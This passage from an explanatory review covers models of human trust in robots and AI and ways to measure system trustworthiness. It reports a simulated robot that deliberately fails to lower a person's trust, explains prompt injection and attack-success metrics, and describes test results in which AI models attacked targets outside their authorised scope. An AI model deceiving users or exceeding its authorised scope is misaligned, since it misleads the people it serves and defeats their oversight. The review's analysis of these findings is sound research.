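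| Kind of model | Inputs | Output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | Earlier trust, recent performance and faults | A trust score after each trial | Each input has a fixed weight |
| Bayesian | Successes and failures, sometimes interventions and trust reports | A probability distribution over trust | People revise their trust by a known rule |
| Decision model with hidden trust | Performance, the person's choices, and the payoffs of possible actions | Probable trust and the machine's best next action | Current trust sums up everything relevant in the shared history |

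Some researchers have added bodily signals to the inputs, although these signals are hard to interpret. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues criticize other models for depending on quantities, such as faith, that nobody has defined well enough to measure. They also distinguish changes in trust over seconds or minutes, hours or days, and years. A model fitted to data from an hour's work may therefore miss how trust develops over a year.

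Their own example formula multiplies how much a person uses the automation by measures of how badly it performs. This makes some sense as a way to infer trust from behaviour, since someone who keeps using a risky machine presumably trusts it. But if the supervisor's use stays constant, each new failure raises her estimated trust, so the formula cannot describe how failures affect her trust.

### The Beta model

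*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses a Bayesian model simple enough to calculate by hand. The model treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two quantities, a and b. The best estimate of trust is a / (a + b). Each robot success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a separate fixed weight to b.

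Suppose the supervisor starts with a = 2 and b = 2. A success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 3 to b because failures affect her more.

| Point in the day | a | b | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 8 successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| After 1 failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| After 15 more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

After eight successes and one failure, her estimated trust in the drone is 10/15 = 0.67. She under-trusts it relative to its record, which is 8 successes in 9 attempts, a rate of 0.89. The drone must then succeed 15 more times for her trust to return to its level before the failure.

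However, nine inspections are a short record. A drone with a true success rate of 0.67 has about a one in seven chance of succeeding in at least eight of nine inspections. Her trust is therefore low compared with the drone's record, but it could still be an accurate estimate of the drone's future performance.

More experience would not close the gap in this model. If the drone has a constant success rate r, trust eventually settles at

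r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With a success rate of 8/9 and weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, the trust estimate is 8/11, or 0.73. Guo and Yang found that failures had more weight than successes for most participants. Either most people permanently under-trust the machines they use, or a reported trust of 0.73 does not mean that someone expects 73 successes in 100.

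### Fitting the model to one person

The Beta model describes each person with four numbers: the starting values of a and b, and the two weights. Guo and Yang's method fits these numbers to the person's own trust reports, while favouring values that were common among earlier users.

Suppose the supervisor reports a trust of 0.65 after the eight successes and one failure. With weights of 1 and 3, the Beta distribution has a density of 3.1 at 0.65. If both weights were 1, b would be 3 and the density would be 1.7. Her report is therefore nearly twice as likely under the unequal weights. For each set of weights and starting values, the software multiplies the densities for all her reports by how common that set was among earlier users. It then picks the set with the highest product.

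Guo and Yang tested the method on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that detected threats. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and reported their trust after every one. The model treated one participant at a time as a new user and learned from the other 38. It received the new user's first 10 reports and then one report in every ten.

Guo and Yang's model had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang removed the information about human interventions that it normally uses. They also did not compare their model with a baseline that repeats each person's latest trust report, which might have done well because most participants' trust stabilized over the trials.

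The prediction error rose from 0.059 with a report every two trials to 0.085 with one every 25, so the model reduces the need for questions but doesn't remove it. The model also fitted some people poorly. Guo and Yang call people whose trust kept fluctuating "oscillators" and those whose trust stayed very low "disbelievers". Four participants reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did.

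### Robots that try to change trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used a decision model to choose the order in which a robot cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As the robot reached for each object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team earned 1 point for each bottle the robot moved successfully, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It lost 4 points if the robot dropped the can and 9 if it dropped the glass, and it earned nothing for objects the person picked up.

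The researchers collected trust ratings and choices from 222 people online. They used these to estimate how successes and failures change trust, and how trust affects the chance that someone intervenes. The resulting plan moved the bottles first, because people would allow this even with little trust, and left the glass until trust had grown. A comparison robot that did not account for trust started with the glass.

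When the robot followed the plan, 201 new online participants intervened 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less often on the glass. With 20 participants and a real robot, the reductions were 100 per cent for the can and 71 per cent for the glass. The robot never failed in these tests, so every intervention was unnecessary and fewer interventions counted as a better result.

It is less clear that the plan gave people good grounds for their trust, because moving three plastic bottles is weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass. If the robot were bad with glasses, seeing it move the bottles could still persuade people to let it handle one, which it might then break.

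Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass 90 per cent of the time. Letting it try earns an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the person should intervene. The best plan was for the robot to try the can first. If the simulated person allowed this, which suggested high trust, the robot deliberately dropped the bottles so that the person would step in before it reached the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the person and robot together averaged −1.36 points with this plan and −1.65 with a plan that maximised trust.

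These simulations support the claim that more trust is not always better. But deliberate failure would mislead a real person into thinking the robot is bad with bottles. The model represents trust as a single number, so it cannot lower trust in the robot's handling of glass alone. A spoken warning about the glass would be more honest and more specific, but the robot arm could not speak.

Other decision models change what the machine communicates. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), participants searched buildings with advice from a robot. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but meeting a gunman while wearing light armour added 20 seconds. The model estimates trust from whether people follow the advice, and workload from how long they take to respond. It then sets how much information the robot gives with its next recommendation,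 since more information can raise trust but takes effort to read. The researchers tested three such policies against a robot that did not adapt, and report that adapting the information can optimise the team's performance.

In this model, the chance that someone follows advice depends only on trust, but people may also follow it to save time. Light armour saves time on average only if the chance of meeting a gunman is below 20 per cent. Someone who thinks the robot's warnings are right half the time should therefore wear heavy armour after a warning, and in the model, this would be a sign of high trust.

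*Getting to Know One Another* (2020) extends decision models to include what a person and a robot each assume about the other's intentions and abilities. Aligning these assumptions raised team performance and trust. Most models still cover one person and one machine, but *TIP* (2023) presents a model for teams with several of each. The model takes inspiration from reputation systems, in which a buyer can learn about an unfamiliar seller from other people's dealings with that seller.

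### Cues when someone seems to over-trust a system

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, infer trust from whether a person lets a drone do an inspection, without assigning trust a number. A person who lets the drone inspect presumably thinks it is the better inspector. They then compare how often the drone and the person inspect correctly. Over-trust means the person relies on the drone despite being the better inspector, and under-trust means the person inspects by hand although the drone would do it better.

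Their software applies this definition in four steps:

1. It records whether the person chooses automatic or manual inspection.
2. It flags the choice if the person chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was more likely to be right.
3. It shows a cue if it has flagged this choice and at least one of the previous two.
4. It repeats the process at the next inspection.

In an online experiment, participants flew a simulated drone to inspect a road for potholes. The researchers told them that manual inspections were right 75 per cent of the time. Automatic inspections were right 90 per cent of the time at first, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and the rate fell to 50 per cent. Four groups received different cues when the software detected over-trust, and a fifth received none. Of the 194 participants, 116 inspected enough checkpoints to be included in the analysis.

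| Cue | Manual choices in good weather | Manual choices in bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |

All four groups with cues chose manual inspection significantly more often in bad weather than in good. The group without cues did not, although it could also see the constant display of the drone's reliability that every group had. In bad weather, only the group with the written warning "This choice might not be a good idea" differed significantly from the group without cues.

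The effect on performance is less certain. In bad weather, the written-warning group was right 72 per cent of the time and the group without cues 60 per cent, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. The written-warning group scored significantly higher on sensitivity, a measure of how well someone distinguishes roads with potholes from those without.

The accuracy figures are close to what the change in choices would produce. Manual inspections in bad weather were right 86 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy should be about 58 per cent if participants choose them 22 per cent of the time, and about 73 per cent if they choose them 63 per cent of the time. The benefit may well be real, but the experiment, with six inspections per person, may have been too small to detect it.

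The experiment doesn't establish that the cues worked because they appeared when over-trust was detected. No group received the written warning at random times, and a sentence that criticises someone's choice might change that choice whenever it appears. Okamura and Yamada also did not measure trust directly, so participants may have obeyed the warning without changing their opinion of the drone. Excluding 78 people left groups of 18 to 29, which may have been less similar than the groups originally assigned at random.

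The software also had information that a real system would lack. The researchers set the drone's reliability themselves and assumed how well people would inspect by hand. On a real bridge, the company would have to estimate both, and a bad estimate could make the software warn the supervisor against the better inspector.

People may also choose automation because it is quicker. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the person's manual success rate by a factor for their willingness to work by hand. With a manual rate of 0.75 and a factor of 0.6, the adjusted rate is 0.45, so the software would not flag someone who used a drone with a success rate of 0.5.

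### CRiDiT's two estimates

CRiDiT (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust) estimates trust and trustworthiness separately and subtracts one from the other. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built the model into a chatbot and tested it on tasks in hiring, finance and law. Five people took part in each area, and the 15 sessions produced 144 logged steps.

The machine-side estimate combines pieces of evidence, each of which divides a total of 1 among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". A positive event starts with 0.7 for trustworthy, 0.1 for untrustworthy and 0.2 for undecided, and a negative event swaps the first two figures. Splitting the undecided part equally gives the positive event a score of 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The software then adjusts the starting figures for the event's severity and context, so 0.8 is not a score from the sessions.

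When two pieces of evidence conflict, the software divides the conflicting part between them according to their strength. Every session began with figures of 0.85, 0 and 0.15, which give a score of 0.925. Combining these with the adjusted figures for a negative event of the highest severity (0.054, 0.504 and 0.442) lowers the score to about 0.73. An older rule, which discards the conflict and rescales what is left, would lower it only to 0.81.

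For the human-side estimate, participants complete a questionnaire after each chatbot answer. They accept or reject the answer and rate its reliability and predictability, their own confidence, and the importance of the task. The software scores acceptances and rejections like the Beta model with equal weights. Starting from a neutral 1 and 1, six acceptances and two rejections give 7/10 = 0.7. The software then combines this score with the ratings, weighting acceptances at 0.845 and ratings at 0.155. The result mostly measures reliance, which correlated only weakly with trust scores in Patton's review.

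The gap is the human-side estimate minus the machine-side estimate. A gap above a threshold counts as over-trust, and one below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust. The thresholds were 0.06 for law, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring. In either case, CRiDiT shows the user a fixed message. The message for over-trust is advice to check the output, and the message for under-trust is that the system generally performs well. The design also calls for instructing the language model to explain uncertainty and limitations in cases of over-trust. For under-trust, the instruction can be to provide a correction.

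One legal session shows how the numbers move.

| Step | Event | Human side | Machine side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session starts | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | First fault | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 5 | Second fault | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | Participant's reaction | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | Correction | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |

Part of the over-trust at step 5 comes from timing. The machine-side estimate fell before the participant saw the faulty answer, but the human-side estimate could change only after the participant had rated that answer. Even allowing for this delay, the human-side estimate did not change after 16 of the 25 faults across all sessions. The fixed messages also had little visible effect. On their own, they left the human-side estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps.

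### Where CRiDiT departed from its requirements

Ding and colleagues wrote six requirements before building CRiDiT and found three ways in which the system departed from them. One concerned the starting score of 0.925, taken from the language model's result on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Participants' initial scores ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so CRiDiT classed all 15 people as under-trusting before the chatbot had answered any questions, although they had reported a fairly positive attitude toward it.

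The thresholds did not work as intended either. The researchers set the lowest threshold for law because they wanted the system to react most readily there. Yet the gap crossed the threshold on 64 per cent of legal steps, compared with 69 per cent in hiring and 82 per cent in finance, because the gaps in the legal sessions were smaller. Overall, the gap crossed the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, which is too often to give users much help in deciding when to be careful.

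The remaining departure concerned the remedy for over-trust, for which the policy prescribed explanations. Explanations that only added information narrowed the gap on 1 of 4 over-trust steps, while corrections narrowed it on all 6. Ding and colleagues conclude that the next version should use corrections for over-trust.

That conclusion needs care because a correction counts as positive evidence, which automatically raises the machine-side estimate. The human-side estimate also rose on 3 of the 6 steps. Correcting a bad answer is useful, but the smaller gap does not show that participants became better at noticing bad answers.

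Hidden observers introduced faults, judged how serious each event was and chose when to issue prompts. The machine-side estimate was therefore their judgement of much of what CRiDiT was supposed to detect, rather than a measurement of the chatbot's output. The observers also seem to have intervened when they noticed trouble, since 8 of the 21 interventions followed a recent drop in the human-side estimate. Participants could see both scores, which may have influenced their ratings. The study did not test whether CRiDiT improved anyone's decisions about hiring, finance or law.

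### Comparing human and machine scores

CRiDiT reports both estimates as numbers from 0 to 1, but nobody has established that 0.7 means the same thing in both. Even the way a researcher rescales a questionnaire can change whether a person's trust counts as well calibrated. Suppose the supervisor rates her trust in the drone as 6 out of 7, and the drone finds 78 per cent of cracks. Ding and colleagues convert such ratings by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, which gives 0.83 and a gap of 0.05. Dividing 6 by 7 gives 0.86 and a gap of 0.08. With a threshold of 0.06, she is well calibrated by the first method but over-trusts the drone by the second.

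The initial questionnaire had a similar fault. Ding and colleagues did not reverse-score the answers about privacy concerns and risk aversion, so more worried participants started with higher trust scores.

Okamura and Yamada's method avoids this problem because it compares two success rates on the same task, but it covers only the choice between the drone and the person. A supervisor who would be right 60 per cent of the time by hand is right to use a drone that is right 80 per cent of the time, even if she expects 95 per cent. The method would not flag her inflated expectation, which could still lead her to skip a check that the bridge needs.

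Ding and colleagues propose comparing the evidence behind the two estimates instead of the estimates themselves. The drone's log might show that it misses four in ten cracks in shaded joints, while the supervisor's record shows that she accepts its labels there without opening the photographs. If the overall trust and performance scores were both 0.85, the difference between them would be zero, which would hide this mismatch. Comparing the records would show where it occurs and suggest a remedy, such as taking a second photograph in better light.

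Such a system needs an outside standard to tell whether the person or the machine is responsible for a mismatch. Ding and colleagues suggest tasks in which people choose among options whose quality is independently known, so that picking a weaker one is clearly the person's mistake. Their own tasks could not provide this standard because they had kept them easy enough for the chatbot to do well except where an observer inserted a fault. This made the faults easy to identify but removed the natural differences in quality that the comparison needs.

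## Tests of the system's own trustworthiness

CRiDiT's figure for the chatbot came largely from hidden observers, so it could not settle how trustworthy the chatbot was. Engineers can measure a system more directly by giving it tasks with known answers, breaking parts of it or attacking it. The bridge company could fly its drone past joints that climbers have already inspected and count the cracks it misses. How well that count predicts the drone's performance next year depends on how many joints it inspected, how closely the test resembled ordinary work and whether anyone will be trying to make the drone fail.

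### Properties and their metrics

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) collects the terms for trustworthiness in more than 60 papers and standards and sorts them into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability", which is roughly how easily a regulator can check and understand the system.

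*A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues) draws on 128 works and proposes nine properties in two groups. Validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience make up a system's ability. Transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability determine whether people can assess that ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for measuring the reliability of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools.

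| Property | One metric | Invented result for the drone | Source of the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Mean time between failures | 4 failures in 200 flight hours, or one every 50 hours | Máté and colleagues |
| Robustness | Success rate under faults, divided by the normal rate | 72% with a weak radio link and 90% normally, or 0.8 | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Predictability | How often a right answer carries higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 85 of 100 pairs of one right and one wrong label | Rabanser and colleagues |
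| Security | Share of attacks that succeed | 3 of 40 attempts to take control | Máté and colleagues |
| Transparency | Level reached in IEEE P7001, a transparency standard | Whether an investigator can find out why it skipped a joint | Máté and colleagues |
| Staying within authorised scope | Share of runs that break no set rule | 995 of 1,000 flights keep clear of traffic | Rabanser and colleagues |

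Some of these scores are misleading unless a second one is reported with them. A drone that labels only half the joints correctly in both good and bad conditions is useless, but it gets a perfect robustness score of 1.

The published lists differ in the properties they include as well as the names they use. Máté and colleagues treat safety as a separate property. Chance and colleagues have no safety category, and their closest is ethics, which includes doing no harm. Máté and colleagues leave fairness and privacy out of their basic list. They argue that these concern what a system ought to do, whereas the nine properties concern whether it does what its designers intended and whether anyone can tell. Neither list has a heading for staying within authorised scope, although this resembles the attribute Bradbury and colleagues call limitation.

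Researchers use "predictable" in different senses. Chance and colleagues group it with "reliable" and "stable", while Rabanser and colleagues call an agent predictable if its stated confidence drops when it is likely to fail. A drone that misses every crack in wet concrete, with full confidence each time, is predictable in the everyday sense but not by their metric.

Máté and colleagues trace the disagreements to differences among authors over what counts as an autonomous system, which features of autonomy matter most, whose interests to consider and how dangerous the application is. For users of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, they drop safety, security and accountability from the list and add privacy, whereas a certification agency would want evidence on all of these.

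Fitting the list to the audience is reasonable, but Máté and colleagues also suggest checking that the resulting scores correlate with stakeholders' perceived trust. When people over-trust a product, that check would favor scores that are too high. A vacuum cleaner whose camera leaks data should score badly on privacy, however much its owners trust it.

### How many failure-free trials are enough

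Suppose the drone makes no mistakes in n trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the company can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100. It needs 3,000 such trials to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. If any trial fails, the company needs more trials to make the same claim.

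| Failures observed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

The test is also hard for good systems to pass. A drone with a true failure rate of one in 20,000 joints is twice as good as the claim requires, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 joints without a failure. To pass comfortably, a manufacturer has to build a system far more reliable than it intends to advertise.

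Testing alone is an impractical way to demonstrate very low error rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this would take 3 billion test hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Claims of such low rates therefore have to rely mainly on evidence about the system's design.

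The formula assumes that the trials are independent, the test conditions match those in use, and the system stays the same. Any of these assumptions can be false without anyone noticing.

Suppose the company collects its 30,000 photographs from ten bridges, and the drone's success depends entirely on the type of concrete. Its test is then closer to ten trials than 30,000, and the upper bound on the share of bridges where the drone fails is 26 per cent. Now suppose the company tests only in sunlight, while 5 per cent of the joints in ordinary work are in shade. The test provides no evidence about those joints. If the drone fails on all of them, its overall failure rate is about 5 per cent, or 500 times the figure the company claims.

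The assumption that the system stays the same may fail if the company updates the drone's software a week after the test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for certifying AI agents at banks, deals with this by attaching every claim to one deployment. A deployment is defined by its model version, tools, credentials, settings and operating environment, among other things. A new model or tool can void or narrow the claim, while some changes need only a partial retest. This is stricter than most advertising, but there is no mathematical reason to count trials of last month's software toward this month's unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter. Records of real operation can supply many more trials than a test can, but the same assumptions apply to them.

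### Consistency across repeated runs

If its errors are independent, a drone that labels 90 per cent of joints correctly has only a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of getting eight in a row right. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all eight right, it would need to be 98.7 per cent accurate on each joint.

A drone's chance of getting eight inspections right can depend on whether it inspects eight different joints or the same joint eight times. Suppose one drone errs at random on 10 per cent of its inspections and another always errs on the same 10 per cent of joints. If the supervisor picks eight joints at random from a large bridge, either drone has a 43 per cent chance of getting all eight right. If she picks one joint at random and has the drone inspect it eight times, the first drone still has a 43 per cent chance of being right every time, but the second has a 90 per cent chance. She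 can learn which joints the second drone gets wrong. The first drone's errors aren't tied to particular joints, but she can find many of them by having it inspect each joint twice and checking where the two labels differ.

This problem is serious for AI agents because they can act differently each time they receive the same request. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks and ran every task five times. One set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

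Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. An agent could therefore get a perfect score by failing every task, so consistency is no substitute for accuracy.

Outcome consistency was low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The scores probably overstate consistency a little because they are based on only five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would score 0.2 on average.

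The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, injected faults such as failed logins, and changed the format of the data. Most models handled the faults and format changes well. Rewording caused more trouble, and how much varied a lot between models. This is odd, because it is normal for a user to write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of growing accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. However, their measure of predictability can rise with accuracy alone. They use the Brier score, here 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. An agent that cannot tell which tasks it will fail, and states its average success rate every time, scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent gain in predictability may therefore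 be a gain in accuracy. The separate test of whether confidence distinguishes successes from failures is more informative here. It showed improvement on the airline tasks but little on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

### Time horizons at different success rates

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses their performance in human working time. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs each agent six times on every task. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50 per cent. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

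In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, to its time-horizon measurements. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's 50 per cent horizon as at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80 per cent horizon as about 4 hours.

These two figures allow a rough calculation for stricter levels. If 16 hours is exact and the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, the odds of success are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours, so each halving of task length doubles the odds.

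| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 96 to 1 | 99% |

An employer who could accept only one failure in a hundred would delegate ten-minute tasks rather than two-day ones. The bottom rows are extrapolated and too unreliable to use for planning. METR declines to publish a 99 per cent horizon because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

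The ratio between the two horizons also differs between models, so the 80 per cent horizon cannot be inferred from the 50 per cent one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent for that earlier model, a ratio of about 11, compared with 4 for Mythos Preview.

An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks of a given length can still perform consistently on individual tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. By Rabanser's formula, this is a consistency of at least 0.67. A user who can identify the tasks in the first third can rely on the agent for those, much as the supervisor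 can rely on a drone whose errors follow a pattern.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50 per cent success "does not address reliable performance". This criticism is fair of the headline number but less so of the underlying data, which include 80 per cent horizons and six runs of each task. METR expects horizons at reliability levels above 80 per cent to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are alike, but it has not measured those horizons.

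The estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that it cannot measure reliably above 16 hours with its tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains the difficulty using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval was 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. With fewer such tasks, the estimates depend more on choices in the analysis. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

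METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work, which weakens the assumption that test conditions match those in use. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program can score all of them automatically and that none involves other agents. METR acknowledges both limits. Naam compares the results with AI companies' internal data, in which the 80 per cent horizon on real tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

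Part of that difference arises because METR times experts who have no background knowledge of each task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. The gap he reports is larger, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. But he estimated METR's horizon for newer models to get those ratios, so they compare a measurement with a projection. The direction of the difference seems clear, but its size is uncertain.

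### When a model marks the answers

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers increasingly use a language model to grade the work. Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, use such a judge in a system that checks an agent's chosen action before it takes effect.

TrustBench has two modes. In the first, it assesses an agent on eight dimensions:

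- accuracy against reference answers
- factual consistency
- integrity of citations
- calibration of confidence
- robustness
- fairness
- timeliness
- safety

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters acts as the judge, scoring the agent's answers for correctness, informativeness and consistency. TrustBench then learns how the agent's stated confidence relates to those scores. If an agent repeatedly reports 90 per cent confidence in answers that the judge scores at 0.6, TrustBench will adjust its next report of 90 per cent to 0.6.

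In the second mode, TrustBench takes a weighted average of this corrected confidence (weight 0.3) and a score from checks that need no answer key (weight 0.7). These include checks of whether a citation is genuine and whether the information is current. A corrected confidence of 0.6 and a check score of 0.9 give 0.18 + 0.63 = 0.81. Depending on the result, TrustBench allows the action, warns about it or blocks it.

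The judge's mistakes carry over into the corrected confidence, just as mistakes in a questionnaire carry over into a classifier trained on it. Suppose a judge accepts 95 per cent of right answers but also 30 per cent of wrong ones. It would give an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time a mark of 92 per cent, and an agent that is right half the time a mark of 62.5 per cent. This overstates the weaker agent's accuracy and shrinks the gap between the two from 45 points to 29. Researchers can correct for this if people mark a sample of the same answers, but they have to do so separately for each kind of task.

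Sharma and colleagues report that TrustBench reduced harmful actions by 87 per cent. They began with a set of actions already identified as harmful and counted how many TrustBench let through. A checker that blocked everything would have achieved 100 per cent, so the result means little without the share of harmless actions that TrustBench also blocked. They describe this share as minimal and task completion as high but give no figures for either.

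The share of actions that are harmful could matter a great deal. If 20 of every 1,000 actions are harmful, a checker that stops 87 per cent of them stops about 17. If it also blocks 5 per cent of the 980 harmless actions, it wrongly blocks 49, and users may soon learn to click past its warnings.

The tasks came from sets of questions on medicine, finance and common misconceptions. In the misconceptions set, a "harmful action" is a false statement, which is very different from an agent moving money. TrustBench also depends on rules written for a particular field. When Sharma and colleagues applied one field's rules to another, harm rates rose by 25 to 35 per cent, for example from 12 per cent of the original harmful actions to about 15 or 16 per cent.

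### Attackers look for the failing case

Security needs a different kind of test, because an attacker chooses the conditions. Suppose a company's bridge-inspection drone mislabels a cracked joint only when a certain pattern of moss surrounds the crack, which happens at 1 joint in 100,000. The drone will probably pass a test on 30,000 joints, and the company can truthfully claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A contractor who wants to hide bad work can then paint that pattern around every crack on a bridge, and the drone will miss them all.

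The company's figure was an average over the joints it happened to test. An attacker does not choose joints at random, so the average does not limit how often an attack succeeds. Even random guessing can work if the attacker can make enough guesses. Someone who can try one random image per second on a copy of software that fails once in 10,000 images has a 66 per cent chance of finding a failure within three hours, and can then exploit it repeatedly.

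*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, separates robustness to deliberate attacks, called adversarial robustness, from robustness to faults, changed surroundings and reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues measure only the second kind, so a high robustness score in their scheme is no evidence that an agent can withstand an attacker.

The usual security metric is the attack success rate, which is how often an attack achieves its goal. AgentDojo, a benchmark in that survey, measures this for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read. It also measures how well the agent does its ordinary work with and without an attack. The ordinary work matters because an agent could avoid these attacks by refusing to read anything, but it would then be useless.

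If 2 per cent of a fixed list of attacks succeed against an agent, a real attacker may succeed more often, because an attacker who knows the list can reuse the attacks that worked or invent new ones. A useful report would give the result of the best attack found and the testers' skill, time and access. If skilled testers fail to break in after a month, that is good evidence that the agent can resist attackers with similar resources, but weaker evidence that it can resist better ones.

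Designers can sometimes make a forbidden action impossible instead of relying on estimates of how often it occurs. Hsu and colleagues propose this for platforms on which a bank's staff build many agents. The platform's software should block certain actions for every agent, whatever the agent has read or decided. Testers then look for any agent that can still take a blocked action, since a single case would disprove the claim that none can. Confidence in that claim rests mainly on how the platform is built.

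### Staying within authorised scope

A system can also leave its authorised scope without an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how often this happens in cybersecurity exercises. The Next Web reported its results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The exercise was simulated, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's filters for blocking dangerous cyber activity, so these are not rates for the public product.

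OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. Both results may be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to stray, and each figure depends on the test as well as the model. A rate of zero should also be reported with the number of runs, since a model that never strayed in 50 runs could still do so about 6 per cent of the time.

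The institute's figure counts completed attacks, which require ability as well as a readiness to leave the permitted area. A weaker model could have a lower rate because its attempts failed. Reporting attempts and completions separately would help a company decide what access to grant.

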